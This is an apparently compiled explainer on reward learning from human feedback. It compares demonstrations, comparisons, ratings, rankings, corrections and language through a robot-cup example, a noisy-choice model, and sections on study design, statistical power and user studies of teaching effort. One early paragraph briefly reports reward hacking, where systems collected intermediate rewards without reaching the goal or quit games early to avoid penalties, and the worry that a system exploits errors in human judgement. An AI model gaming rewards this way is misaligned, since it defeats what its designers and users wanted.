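# User studies comparing demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and language for teaching rewards

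## What does it mean to teach a machine a reward, and what forms can the teaching take?

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system works out what a person wants from that person's feedback. The person can show the task, choose the better of two attempts, rate or rank attempts, push a robot onto a better path, or say what should change. Many papers call these feedback types "modalities." User studies have people teach the same task through more than one type, and compare how well the machine learns and how much effort the teaching takes.

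The person teaches the robot a reward function, a rule that scores trajectories so that the behaviour the person wants gets the highest score. A trajectory is one complete attempt at a task, recorded as a sequence of states (such as the positions of the robot's arm and a cup) and actions (how the motors move). The robot can then search for the trajectory with the highest score, even in places where nobody has taught it. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, give this as the reason for learning a reward instead of just altering a path: if a person has corrected the robot to move closer to one table, it will also move closer to a second.

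A programmer could write the reward function by hand, but success in many applications is hard to define and measure. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that rewarding only success often gives a learning system too little information to learn from, so designers also reward behaviour that usually accompanies success. In what researchers call reward hacking, some systems have then collected these intermediate rewards without reaching the goal, and others have quit a game early to avoid a penalty.

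Reward weights are hard to set even when everyone agrees on what matters. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes a robot arm that had to balance efficient movement against keeping suitable distances from a person and a table. A designer who raises the weight on efficiency to smooth the motion in one setting may make the arm pass too close to the person in another. Hand-set weights gave good behaviour in two training layouts, but many other weightings gave the same behaviour there, and some of them failed in two new layouts. Two more pieces of feedback, an improved path and a choice between two paths, ruled out the weightings that failed.

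Feedback is no guarantee either. Kaufmann and colleagues also report the worry that a system may learn to exploit errors in human judgement.

### One cup, six ways of teaching

A robot arm has to take a cup across a table, and a laptop lies on the direct route. Bajcsy, O’Malley and colleagues, in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, gave this task to participants in 2017, and Losey and colleagues also used it. The reward has two features, distance from the laptop and speed (in the original experiments, the length of the path), and each feature has a weight:

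r(trajectory) = w_laptop × distance score + w_speed × speed score

Suppose the arm can take only three paths, with the made-up scores below, and the person's true weights are 3 for the laptop and 2 for speed.

| Path | Distance score | Speed score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight over the laptop | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Narrow detour | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Wide detour | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.8 |

The robot can compute the scores but does not know the weights. Only the ratio of the laptop weight to the speed weight affects its choice of path, because doubling both weights leaves the order of the paths unchanged. The straight path is best if the ratio is below 2/3, the narrow detour if it is between 2/3 and 2, and the wide detour if it is above 2. The true ratio is 1.5, so the narrow detour is best. We assume for now that the person makes no mistakes.

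A **demonstration** is a trajectory that the person produces to show how the task should be done. The person guides the arm by hand or remote control, moving the cup along the narrow detour. The robot can conclude that this path is better than the other two, so the ratio lies between 2/3 and 2. It can't tell which of the other two is worse. The method also assumes that the person can produce a good path and wants the robot to take that same path. Kaufmann and colleagues note that people often demonstrate behaviour different from what they would prefer a machine to adopt.

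In a **comparison**, the person chooses the better of two trajectories or outputs, such as chatbot answers. Picking the narrow detour over the straight path shows that the ratio of the laptop's importance to speed's is above 2/3, but sets no upper limit. A robot that took the laptop to be a thousand times as important as speed would make the same choice, yet it would then carry the cup the long way round.

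A **rating** is a score for one trajectory or output on a fixed scale. Suppose the person gives the straight path 2 out of 5, and the robot treats that number as the reward itself. The path's distance score is 0, so the laptop weight drops out of the sum and the robot learns only that the speed weight is 2. The person marked the path down because of the laptop, but the robot can't tell that from the rating. A second rating, 3 for the narrow detour, would settle both weights, provided that the person scores both paths against the same fixed standard. People may not do this, since Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people reward and punish a robot relative to what they expected of it.

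A **ranking** orders three or more trajectories or outputs from best to worst. The person puts the narrow detour first, the wide one second and the straight path last. The ratio must be at least 1 because the wide detour beats the straight path, and at most 2 because the narrow detour beats the wide one. These bounds are tighter than those from the demonstration, which left the losing paths unordered. The ranking doesn't give the sizes of the gaps, so the robot cannot infer from it that the first two paths are almost equally good and the third is much worse.

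A **correction** is a change the person makes to a trajectory that the robot proposed or is carrying out. As the arm heads for the laptop, the person pushes it sideways. Both Bajcsy and colleagues and Losey and colleagues turn the push into an estimate of the path the person intended, and then shift the weights towards the features of that path:

new weights = old weights + α × (features of the intended path − features of the robot's path)

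The push determines the direction in which the weights change, and the constant α, chosen by the designer, determines how far they move. Suppose the robot starts with a laptop weight of 0 and a speed weight of 1, and a push turns the straight path into the narrow detour. This raises the distance feature by 0.6 and lowers the speed feature by 0.4. With α = 1, the new weights are 0.6 and 0.6, and the arm takes the narrow detour from then on. With α = 0.5, they are 0.3 and 0.8, so the straight path still scores highest and the person has to push again. A push can also change features the person didn't mean to change. Losey and colleagues give the example of someone who tilts the cup while moving it closer to the table.

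**Language feedback** is a spoken or written description of what the person wants or how the behaviour should change. "Stay away from the laptop" names the feature that matters, which none of the other types does. It doesn't specify how far away is far enough or how much speed the person would give up for that distance, so both detours comply. Bıyık notes two practical advantages in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*: the person needs to watch only one trajectory before commenting, and the aspect they choose to comment on is a clue to what they care about.

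Two limits apply to all six types. The robot learns weights only for features that someone has already supplied, so if it has no feature for the tilt of the cup, the simple weighted sum cannot represent a lesson about tilt. The room also limits what feedback can teach. Even a complete ranking of the three paths leaves every ratio from 1 to 2 possible, and a different table might require the robot to know whether the ratio is 1.2 or 1.8. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, prove more generally that unlimited feedback from one environment can leave the reward ambiguous if another environment involves trade-offs between features that never arise in the first.

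### Feedback as a noisy choice

Real teachers make mistakes, and a robot that treats every answer as correct will learn those mistakes too. Jeon and colleagues proposed a model of noisy feedback that covers nearly all of these types. It treats each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, where the person is more likely, but not certain, to pick a better option. Because the reward function scores only trajectories, not shoves or sentences, the model uses a grounding function to map each option to a trajectory or a distribution over trajectories. The probability that a person picks an option grows exponentially with the reward of the trajectories it maps to.

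For a comparison between trajectories A and B, this gives a formula that statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = exp(β r(A)) / (exp(β r(A)) + exp(β r(B)))

The rationality coefficient β measures how reliably the person's feedback follows the reward. At β = 0 the person answers at random, and at very large values they almost never err. Let A be the narrow detour, with r(A) = 3, and B the straight path, with r(B) = 2. The person picks the detour with probability 0.525 at β = 0.1, 0.731 at β = 1 and 0.993 at β = 5. The formula depends only on the gap between the two rewards multiplied by β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. Answers alone therefore cannot distinguish a careful person with weak preferences from a careless person with strong ones.

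The coefficient β also determines how much a robot should learn from one answer. Suppose the robot thinks the weights are equally likely to be 3 and 2, which are the true weights, or 0 and 2, which would mean that only speed counts. Under the second hypothesis, the detour is worth 1.2 and the straight path 2, so choosing the detour would be a mistake. After the person chooses the detour, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the true weights from 50% to 52% if β is 0.1, to 70% if β is 1, and to 98% if β is 5. A robot will therefore infer too much from each answer if it assumes too high a β, and too little if it assumes too low a β.

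*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* derives the exponential form in an appendix from the idea that people settle for good enough. If we know only that a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by some average amount, the probability distribution that adds no further assumption is exponential. A larger average shortfall corresponds to a smaller β.

The feedback types then differ in their options and in their grounding:

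| Feedback type | Options | What each option maps to |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | The trajectory itself |
| Demonstration | Every feasible trajectory | The trajectory itself |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given | The robot's path, bent smoothly to pass through the new point |
| Language | Every sentence the person could have said | All trajectories that fit the sentence, each equally likely |

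A ranking fits the formula as a series of choices, first the best of three and then the better of the remaining two. Ratings fit less well. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) treats the scores on the scale as the options and maps each of them to the trajectory that the person rated. Every score then leads to the same trajectory and the same reward, so the formula by itself would make a 1 as likely as a 5. A learner needs an additional rule that links scores to rewards. Jeon and colleagues supply such a rule for simple praise and blame, mapping praise to what the robot did and blame to what the person had expected it to do.

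Under this model, a person is less likely to pick the best option when there are more options to choose from. With β = 5, our person picks the narrow detour over the straight path 99.3% of the time. If we ask the same person for a demonstration, and the wide detour is also available, the model predicts that they will show the narrow detour only 73% of the time, because the wide one is almost as good. A real arm has a vast number of feasible paths, many of them close to the best, so even a careful teacher is very unlikely to give an exactly optimal demonstration. However, the demonstration is evidence against every path that the person could have shown and did not.

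That last step can also go wrong. In a comparison the robot knows the options because it displayed them, but in a demonstration it has to assume them, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption can lead to a worse estimate of the reward. If a shelf stops the person from leading the arm along the wide detour, a robot that still counts that detour as an option will conclude, without evidence, that the person rejected it, and will put the ratio below 2.

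For corrections, the designer can choose which options to assume the person had. If the options are all possible pushes, a moderate push suggests that the person did not want the arm to go further, which sets an upper limit on the ratio. Larian and colleagues instead treat a correction as a comparison between the corrected path and the original one, so the same push sets only the lower limit of 2/3.

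Language requires the most grounding. The options in a comparison are already trajectories, so the robot can score them directly. To score "Stay away from the laptop", the robot must first work out which trajectories fit it. If both detours fit, the sentence scores their average reward, 2.9. "Take the shortest way" fits only the straight path and scores 2. A person choosing between just these two sentences would say the first with probability 0.71 at β = 1. This calculation depends on what the robot takes "away" to mean, and if it gets that wrong, it will learn the wrong reward from a clear instruction. Considering what the person could have said instead helps a little. Jeon and colleagues discuss the instruction "Do not go into the water", which a robot could obey by never moving. Someone who wanted the robot to do nothing would have said so, and a model that includes that sentence among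 the options can take this into account.

The model predicts that a demonstration teaches more than a comparison when feedback is scarce, and that comparisons teach more once there are many of them. In the cup example, one demonstration confines the ratio to between 2/3 and 2, one comparison sets only a lower limit, and comparisons of every pair of paths narrow the range to between 1 and 2. Larian and colleagues found the same reversal using computed feedback instead of human participants. With five queries (requests for one piece of feedback each), demonstrations left the fewest candidate reward functions, and with unlimited feedback, comparisons did. Jeon and colleagues also found it in simulated grid worlds with 50 different true rewards, where demonstrations were the best feedback to request early on and comparisons were the best later. Both analyses assume a teacher who never makes mistakes,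 and only experiments with people can show how noisy each type of feedback is in practice.

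## How is a fair comparison between feedback types set up?

Before measuring how noisy each feedback type is, experimenters have to decide whose reward people teach, how much feedback of each type they give, whether each person uses every type, and which algorithm turns the feedback into a reward. Any of these decisions can bias the result towards one type, and a later section traces conflicting findings to them.

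### Whose reward people teach

An experimenter can assign participants a reward to teach, so that the right answer is known, or let them teach what they want. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), participants taught an agent that moved over coloured tiles. An on-screen list showed how many points each colour was worth, and completing the task earned another 250. When the reward is assigned, the experimenter can compute how much reward the agent loses by acting on what it learned. The experimenter can also estimate the rationality coefficient β for each feedback type from how closely people's answers follow the assigned reward.

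Assigning participants a reward makes the study less realistic. They have to apply someone else's scoring rule, and some of their mistakes will come from misreading it or adding it up wrong. If we told people in the cup task that distance from the laptop counts 3 and speed counts 2, they would have to work out that the narrow detour beats the wide one by 0.2. People protecting their own laptop would do no sums, but they might be unsure how much delay they would accept until they had seen the arm move, and a study with an assigned reward would miss that uncertainty.

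When people teach their own preferences, the experimenter doesn't know the true reward and so cannot compute regret. Experimenters usually test instead whether the learned reward predicts the person's further choices, or ask how satisfied the person is with the robot's final behaviour.

### What to hold equal

Each participant in the tile study gave 25 demonstrations and 25 comparisons. A demonstration usually takes longer than a comparison, so equal numbers usually take unequal time. Suppose a demonstration takes two minutes and a comparison takes 20 seconds. In the 50 minutes needed for 25 demonstrations, the same person could answer 150 comparisons. The noisy-choice model predicts that demonstrations work better when feedback is scarce and comparisons work better when it is plentiful. Demonstrations could therefore do better with equal numbers and comparisons with equal time, even with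 the same people and the same robot. An experimenter can report both results by logging the time of every answer and the regret after it.

Effort is harder to equalise than the number of pieces of feedback or the time spent, since nobody knows how tiring a feedback type is before people have tried it. Pushing a robot arm for ten minutes takes a different amount of effort from watching videos for ten minutes. Most experimenters would do better to fix the number or the time and measure effort as an outcome.

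Participants in each group should also know the same amount about the robot. Someone who answers comparisons watches the robot's attempts, whereas someone who gives demonstrations may see nothing of what it has learned so far. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes an experiment on this difference with a real robot arm. In one condition the robot only requested demonstrations. In another it first carried out a trajectory based on what it had learned, and in a third it named, in words, the feature it was uncertain about. People gave demonstrations in all three, so the design isolates the effect of what they knew beforehand. If only one group in a study sees the robot's mistakes, the benefit of seeing them will be wrongly attributed to that group's feedback type.

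### Who gives which feedback

If each person uses every feedback type, careful and careless teachers contribute equally to all of them, but using the first type can affect how people use the second. In the tile study everyone gave the demonstrations first, so by the time they reached the comparisons they had practised reading the list of points, and may also have been tired. Practice would improve their comparisons and tiredness would worsen them, but because the order was fixed, it is impossible to tell how large either effect was.

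The standard way to control for order effects is to have half the participants start with each feedback type. This cancels the effects of practice and fatigue if they are equal for both types, but it does not cancel an effect that occurs in only one order. For example, a person who has just compared several of the robot's paths may copy a good one when asked for a demonstration, but giving demonstrations first provides no such help with comparisons.

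Using a separate group for each feedback type avoids this problem. *How Much Progress Did I Make?* (2024) reports online studies in which one group judged how much progress a robot had made on its task and another group rated the robot. Both groups watched the same demonstrations in the same order, so the recordings could not explain a difference in their answers. But the groups were small (20 people each in the first study and 18 in the second), so one may by chance have contained more patient people, which could also affect the answers. Separate groups also need far more participants, as the power calculation below shows.

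### Which algorithm does the learning

The cleanest design runs all the feedback through one algorithm, which the noisy-choice model of Jeon and colleagues makes possible. The algorithm still needs a value of β for each feedback type, which sets how reliably people are assumed to choose the higher-reward option. Setting β too high for demonstrations will make them look worse than they are.

Many studies compare whole systems, each with its own algorithm and its own permitted feedback. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences* (2022) presents a method that learns from all three kinds of feedback and compares it with several other algorithms in an in-person study. Two of these, behavioural cloning (which copies the demonstrated actions) and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, cannot learn from comparisons. The new method had lower regret than all the other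 algorithms on one task, and lower than two of them on the other two tasks. These results are good evidence for the system, but they provide little evidence about whether comparisons or corrections are better than demonstrations, because the algorithm changed along with the feedback.

The algorithm also affected what people did. With those two rival algorithms, participants could correct just part of the robot's motion, but after two demonstrations the robot was still so far from the intended task that they kept demonstrating the whole trajectory. A weak learning algorithm can thus make people avoid a feedback type that would have worked with a better algorithm. A camera check, described in the section on ratings and rankings, is one way to separate the teacher's errors from the algorithm's.

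### Measuring what the robot learned

Regret is the reward lost by acting on the learned reward instead of the true one. In the cup task, the narrow detour has a reward of 3 and the wide one has a reward of 2.8, so a robot that takes the wide detour has a regret of 0.2. If it goes straight over the laptop, its regret is 1.

A second measure is the correlation between the learned and the true reward over a set of trajectories. It is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. Doubling all the learned weights does not change the correlation.

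The third is the share of choices predicted correctly on held-out pairs, which are comparisons the person answered but the algorithm wasn't trained on. It can be measured without knowing the true reward, so it also works when people teach their own preferences. However, people answer inconsistently, which limits the score. If a person's β is 1, even a robot using the exact true reward will predict their choice between the narrow detour and the straight path only 73% of the time. Held-out pairs may also favour an algorithm trained on comparisons, because the test and training data have the same form.

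These measures can disagree badly. Take two robots that learned different weights for the cup task, and suppose that the person answers the held-out pairs without error:

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weights (laptop, speed) | 3 and 1 | 0.7 and 1 |
| Path taken | Wide detour | Narrow detour |
| Regret | 0.2 | 0 |
| Correlation with the true reward | 0.95 | −0.26 |
| Held-out pairs predicted | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

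Robot B has lower regret, robot A has higher correlation, and they tie on the held-out pairs. If a box blocks the narrow detour, the wide detour becomes the best path. Robot A takes it, but robot B goes straight over the laptop, with a regret of 0.8. Robot B had found the right path before the box was added, even though its learned reward was poor. Regret is therefore most informative when the experimenter measures it in layouts the person did not teach in.

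### Measuring what the teaching cost the person

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is the most common workload questionnaire. It has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. A typical item is "How mentally demanding was the task?" In *Scaling Robot Supervision to Hundreds of Hours with RoboTurk* (2019), people answered on 21-point scales after remotely controlling robot arms, and the researchers added up the six averages. The total was 76.9 for stacking a tower, 53.9 for searching for an object and 51.5 for laying out laundry. The last two totals are close, but the search was more mentally demanding (12.2 against 9.3), so the separate scales are worth reporting.

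The performance scale measures how well people think they did, so a poor algorithm can raise the workload score of an easy feedback type. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026), which compares demonstrations given by guiding the arm by hand, using a joystick, and gesturing, has the same problem. Its composite workload score includes reverse-scored satisfaction with the teaching quality, so two methods that took equal effort would get different workload scores if one left people less happy with the result.

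The System Usability Scale is a questionnaire about the system as a whole. It has ten statements, such as "I thought the system was easy to use", which people answer from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Positive and negative statements alternate. A 4 is worth three points on a positive statement and one point on a negative one. Multiplying the total by 2.5 gives a score from 0 to 100.

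Questionnaires depend on people's memory and honesty, so some experimenters add a second task. The participant presses a button at every beep while teaching, and slower presses suggest that the teaching takes more attention. If presses take 400 milliseconds on average during comparisons and 550 during demonstrations, demonstrations seem to demand more attention. This evidence is less convincing when the participant is also holding the robot's arm, because a busy hand is slower to reach the button even when the teaching takes little attention.

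The simplest measure is satisfaction with the final behaviour, rated from 1 to 7 on a question such as "How satisfied are you with the way the robot now carries the cup?" This is different from liking the teaching method. In the survey for *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024), people answered questions about how fast the robot adapted and how its learning affected their trust, then chose whether they preferred comparisons or language overall. Someone might choose language because it was pleasant to use or because the robot learned more from it, and a single choice doesn't show which reason applied or how strong the preference was.

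### How many participants are enough?

A significance test calculates the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the feedback types did not really differ. By convention, researchers call the result significant if that probability is below 5%. Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues (2022) explain in *Have I Got the Power?* that a study's power is its chance of detecting a difference of a given size if that difference exists, and that the usual minimum is 80%.

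Suppose every participant uses both demonstrations and comparisons. For each person we subtract one regret from the other, which leaves one number per person. The standardised difference d is the mean of these numbers divided by their standard deviation, and the test statistic for n participants is

t = d × √n

With many participants, a two-sided 5% test (one that looks for an advantage in either direction) counts t as significant if it is above 1.96 or below −1.96. From one sample to another, t varies around its average with a standard deviation of about 1. For it to land above 1.96 in 80% of studies, its average has to be 0.84 higher, or 2.80. The smallest difference that a study can reliably detect is then

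d ≈ 2.80 / √n

For 72 participants this gives 0.33. The formula underestimates the detectable difference for small samples, because the standard deviation is estimated from only a few people. The threshold for t rises to 2.26 with ten participants and 2.45 with seven, and the exact calculation gives detectable differences of about 1.0 and 1.3.

| Participants | Difference detected 80% of the time | Chance of detecting d = 0.5 | 95% confidence interval if the observed difference is zero |
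|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.3 | 20% | −0.92 to 0.92 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 29% | −0.72 to 0.72 |
| 72 | 0.33 | 99% | −0.23 to 0.23 |

If the differences between people follow a bell curve, d = 1.3 means that about 90% of people teach better with the same feedback type. The share is 84% at d = 1.0, 69% at 0.5, and 63% at 0.33. A study with seven participants can therefore reliably detect only an advantage that nearly everyone shares.

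The number of participants determines what a null result means. If a study of seven people finds no significant difference, one feedback type may still be much better. Even if one type suited 69% of people better, four out of five studies of that size would miss the difference, as would seven out of ten studies with ten people. With 72 people and an observed difference near zero, we can rule out an advantage that large, though not a small one.

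The best way to report a null result is to state how large an effect it rules out. For example, *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), a study from outside robotics, tested whether labelling a partner as human or AI changes how much people cooperate in a group game. From 236 group interactions, it concluded that any effect of the label was smaller than about four tokens, the game's currency.

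Small samples also make significant results misleading. With seven participants, an observed difference must be at least 0.92 to be significant. If the true difference is 0.5, every significant result in the right direction will overstate it by more than 80%. The University of Chicago's *How Many Participants Should I Recruit?*, a guide for human-robot interaction researchers, recommends taking the expected effect size from a similar study, or assuming a medium one if none is available. A researcher who takes the effect size from a small published study will probably recruit too few people.

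A study needs more people if each group uses only one feedback type. Bartlett and colleagues calculate that detecting an effect of d = 0.5 takes 128 people, 64 in each group, and that power is below 50% with 30 in each. If each person uses both types, 34 people are enough, provided that the two scores have a correlation of 0.5 across people. The first online study of progress judgements had two groups of 20, which is enough to reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.9 or larger.

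### What preregistration adds, and how often researchers do it

An experiment that compares feedback types gives the researcher many results to choose from. It might measure regret, correlation, held-out choices, reaction time, satisfaction and scores on two questionnaires. If two feedback types were identical and these seven measures were independent, the chance of finding at least one significant difference at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. The researcher also decides which participants to exclude and when to stop recruiting. In many of these studies, the researchers invented one of the methods being compared, and they may honestly believe that the analysis favouring it is the most sensible.

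Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses and the analysis plan before collecting the data. If the plan names regret as the main outcome, readers can see that a later claim about satisfaction was an afterthought. Researchers may still change the plan. The team behind the cooperation experiment dropped its planned power calculation when a pilot showed effects near zero, and reported the change. One researcher interviewed for *Embracing Transparency* (2024), a study of 18 early-career researchers in human-computer interaction, mistakenly believed that such changes weren't allowed. Preregistration doesn't make a design fair, because a researcher can preregister a comparison with a badly chosen rival algorithm.

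There is some indirect evidence that preregistration matters. *Brain Association Studies in 2024* covers 515 studies that looked for links between brain measures and psychological traits. Of the 26 preregistered studies, 81% reported a significant effect, compared with 97% of the rest, although typical sample sizes were similar. Researchers who preregister may differ in other ways, and 26 is a small number, but the gap is what we would expect if preregistration limits how much researchers search for a significant result.

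Power analysis and preregistration are both rare in human-robot interaction research. Bartlett and colleagues looked at 68 papers with experiments from two major conferences in 2019 and 2020. Five reported a power analysis, and only three of those had used it to choose the sample size. The closest count for preregistration comes from research on robots and children. *A Systematic Review on Reproducibility in Child-Robot Interaction* (2023) found it in 3.4% of 296 papers, and the median study had 25 participants. According to the review, many conferences and journals do not require preregistration, and some researchers fear reviewers will penalise them for exploratory analyses. The rate in psychology was not much higher, at about 7% in 2022, according to *Assessing Questionable and Responsible Research Practices in Psychology Master's Theses*.

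Newer work suggests slow change but gives no updated percentage for the field. In the neighbouring field of human factors, *Sample Size Justifications and Open Science Practices in Human Factors (2020–2024)* (Moussaoui, Marra-Dotts and colleagues, 2025) found that most articles in the journal *Human Factors* mentioned no such practices. *Would Human-Robot Interaction Conferences Benefit From More Formal Reporting?* (Holthaus, Rossi and colleagues) tested a form that asks researchers to justify their sample size and report any preregistration. Seven of the nine experienced authors who tried it agreed that making it mandatory would benefit the field. *BPM-HRI* (Holthaus, Hernández García and colleagues, 2026) still describes a lack of shared resources for designing statistically sound experiments.

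For *Predictive robot eyes shape visual attention, performance, and trust*, researchers calculated that they needed 42 participants, recruited 51 to allow for exclusions and technical failures, and ended up with 42. They then preregistered a repeat of the whole experiment and ran it.

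## Which forms of feedback do people find easiest to give?

In *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021) compared four types of feedback in a study of 144 online participants. Participants found demonstrating a task among the easiest, and marking the best part of an existing attempt the hardest. The study found no support for the common assumption that people find it easier to judge a machine's behaviour than to demonstrate a task because judging takes fewer inputs.

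### Four types of feedback and two tasks

Koppol and colleagues group the feedback types in the research literature by what a person sees and how they can respond. Suppose an attempt at a task has ten steps, with four possible actions at each step. A person demonstrating the task watches nothing first and can produce any of 4¹⁰ (about a million) action sequences. A person giving an attempt a thumbs up or down watches ten steps and chooses between two responses. Comparing two attempts also allows two responses, but the person watches twenty steps. Marking the good steps of one attempt allows 2¹⁰ (1,024) responses. The researchers expected mental effort to rise with the number of possible responses and the length of the response, which would make demonstrating the hardest.

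They call the four groups showing, categorising, sorting and evaluating, and the experiment used one simple example of each. The two tasks were landing a simulated lunar lander upright between flag posts and captioning photographs with a single word.

| Group | Feedback types it includes | Lunar lander | Captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing | Demonstrations | Fly the lander with the keyboard | Type a caption |
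| Categorising | Labels, reward and punishment | Give one video a thumbs up or down | Give one caption a thumbs up or down |
| Sorting | Comparisons, rankings | Choose the better of two videos | Choose the better of two captions |
| Evaluating | Corrections, critiques | Mark the best portion of one video with a slider | Mark the parts of the photo that best justify a caption |

Each task had 72 participants, and every participant used all four types of feedback. The experimenters used every possible order of the types equally often. For each type, participants read instructions, saw an example of a good answer, practised, and then answered five questions. Meanwhile, they had to press a key whenever a coloured circle on the screen turned pink.

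The experimenters timed the answers and key presses, and after each answer they asked participants how confident they were. After finishing with each type of feedback, participants rated its mental effort, frustration, complexity and ease of use, and how confident they had felt using it. At the end they ranked all four types.

### What participants found easy and hard

This table lists the statistically significant differences and the order in which participants ranked the feedback types. "Thumbs" means giving a thumbs up or down.

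| Measure | Lunar lander | Captions |
|---|---|---|
| Mental effort | Marking highest; comparing higher than thumbs | Marking highest |
| Time per answer | Marking longest; comparing longer than thumbs and demonstrating | Marking longest |
| Confidence in each answer | Demonstrating and thumbs higher than comparing and marking | Demonstrating highest; thumbs higher than comparing and marking |
| Confidence with the type overall | Marking lowest | Marking lowest; demonstrating higher than comparing |
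| Frustration | Marking highest | Marking highest |
| Unnecessary complexity | Marking highest | Marking highest; comparing higher than thumbs |
| Ease of use | Marking lowest | Marking lowest |
| Reaction time to the circle | Demonstrating slower than thumbs | Marking fastest |
| Order of preference | Demonstrating, comparing, thumbs, marking | Thumbs, comparing, demonstrating, marking |

The other three types were much closer to each other than to marking. Because four types make six pairs, Koppol and colleagues counted a difference in the questionnaire ratings as significant only if its p-value was below 0.0083, a sixth of the usual 0.05. By the formula in the previous section, a study of 72 people can reliably detect a difference of roughly 0.4 standard deviations at that threshold, so demonstrating and giving thumbs could still differ slightly in effort.

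People sometimes preferred feedback that was harder to give. In the lander task they ranked comparing above thumbs, even though comparing took longer, felt harder and left them less sure of their answers. They ranked demonstrating first for the lander but third for captions, even though they were more confident in the captions they typed than in any other answers. Demonstrating may have ranked higher for the lander because flying it is a game, while captioning photos is closer to office work. The paper gives the rankings without the vote counts, so some of them may have been close.

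The researchers were surprised that people found demonstrating easy, since demonstrations offer by far the most possible responses to choose from. They suggest that people take mental shortcuts. Someone flying the lander does not consider every possible flight, and someone captioning a photo does not consider every word they know.

These shortcuts would mislead a robot that assumes people considered every feasible path, because it would treat paths they never thought of as paths they rejected.

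### How far the experiment can be trusted

Koppol and colleagues did not use any of the answers to learn a reward. They estimated performance from speed and stated confidence, so we don't know whether a learner would have learned more from the demonstration flights than from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, or whether the participants who felt confident flew well.

We also can't conclude much about corrections, because nobody in the experiment changed an attempt. Koppol and colleagues grouped corrections with marking because in both cases the person picks out part of an attempt. But someone who pushes a robot arm away from a laptop already knows what is wrong, whereas people in the experiment had to judge which portion of a flight was best. This was often a strange question, because half of the videos showed failed landings. For captions, they had to justify an image-recognition program's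 label, which may have been wrong. These questions, rather than marking itself, may have caused some of the frustration.

The two measures of mental load contradict each other. In the caption task, people rated marking as the most effortful type, but they reacted to the circle fastest while marking, which is supposed to indicate a low load. Koppol and colleagues suggest that people spent longer on marking and so had more opportunities to respond to the circle. In the lander task, the slow reactions during demonstrations may only mean that pilots were busy steering and watching the lander. The effort ratings are more believable because the types that people rated as effortful also took them longer.

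The paper also appears to contain a misprint. For mental effort, it gives chi-square statistics of about 10⁻¹³ and 4 × 10⁻¹⁵, with probabilities below 0.1%. A chi-square test on four conditions needs a statistic above 16 to reach that probability, and a value near zero would mean that people rated all four types almost identically. The authors may have printed the probabilities in place of the statistics. The effort results in the table above come from the tests that compare two types at a time, which do not have this problem.

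### Do other studies agree?

Newer studies also offer little evidence that comparing is mentally easier than demonstrating, but they suggest that marking and correcting can be easy in some settings.

Demonstrating a task on a real robot arm is physical work. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, had 12 people answer comparison questions about a simulated arm carrying a mug of coffee. They compared these people's workload ratings with those of 12 people from *Robots That Know What to Ask*, who had guided a real arm by hand. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for comparisons and 31.7 for demonstrations. Overall workload was 17.4 for comparisons and 24.2 for demonstrations, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). Without physical demand, the scores were 20.1 and 22.7.

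In the lander experiment, Merker and colleagues didn't find a significant difference in mental effort between these two types either. But with two groups of 12, they could reliably detect only differences of about 1.2 standard deviations or more, so they could have missed a considerable one.

How hard a task is to demonstrate also depends on the controls. In *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025), participants practised until they felt confident enough to begin. They needed less practice to guide the arm by hand than to control it through virtual reality or with a spacemouse, a desktop controller for moving things in three dimensions. The lunar lander had only four keyboard commands, so giving demonstrations with it was probably easier than with most robot arms.

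Comparisons can also be easy or hard, depending on which trajectories people see. *CRED* (2026) presents a method for choosing the trajectories and designing the environment where they take place. Participants rated how easy it was to choose in its comparisons at a median of 6 out of 7, compared with 4.5 and 5 for two other methods, and reported a lower workload.

Merker and colleagues made comparisons less demanding by first telling people which feature the robot was uncertain about, such as the distance from a person. Changing the robot's assumptions so that it asked more useful questions improved learning but had no effect on workload, so questions that teach the robot more are not necessarily easier to answer. Some participants disliked being told what to focus on, and one said they preferred to balance the features themselves.

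Two studies of people who annotate text for language models are more favourable to marking and correcting. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds to choose the better of two long answers, and 455 seconds to choose and also mark passages in both. They had to read both answers carefully to choose, so marking probably added little work. In the lander and caption tasks, by contrast, people had to study an attempt solely to mark it.

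*onPanda* (2026) describes a tool for correcting a language model's output piece by piece. Annotators selected a replacement from a list of candidates more than twice as often as they typed one. They rated the tool's workload at 3.1 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 5.4 and 6.8 for two existing tools. One annotator complained that ranking had required keeping a very long text in mind. This is weak evidence, since there were only three annotators and the developers were testing their own tool. But the study did test actual corrections, which the experiment by Koppol and colleagues did not include.

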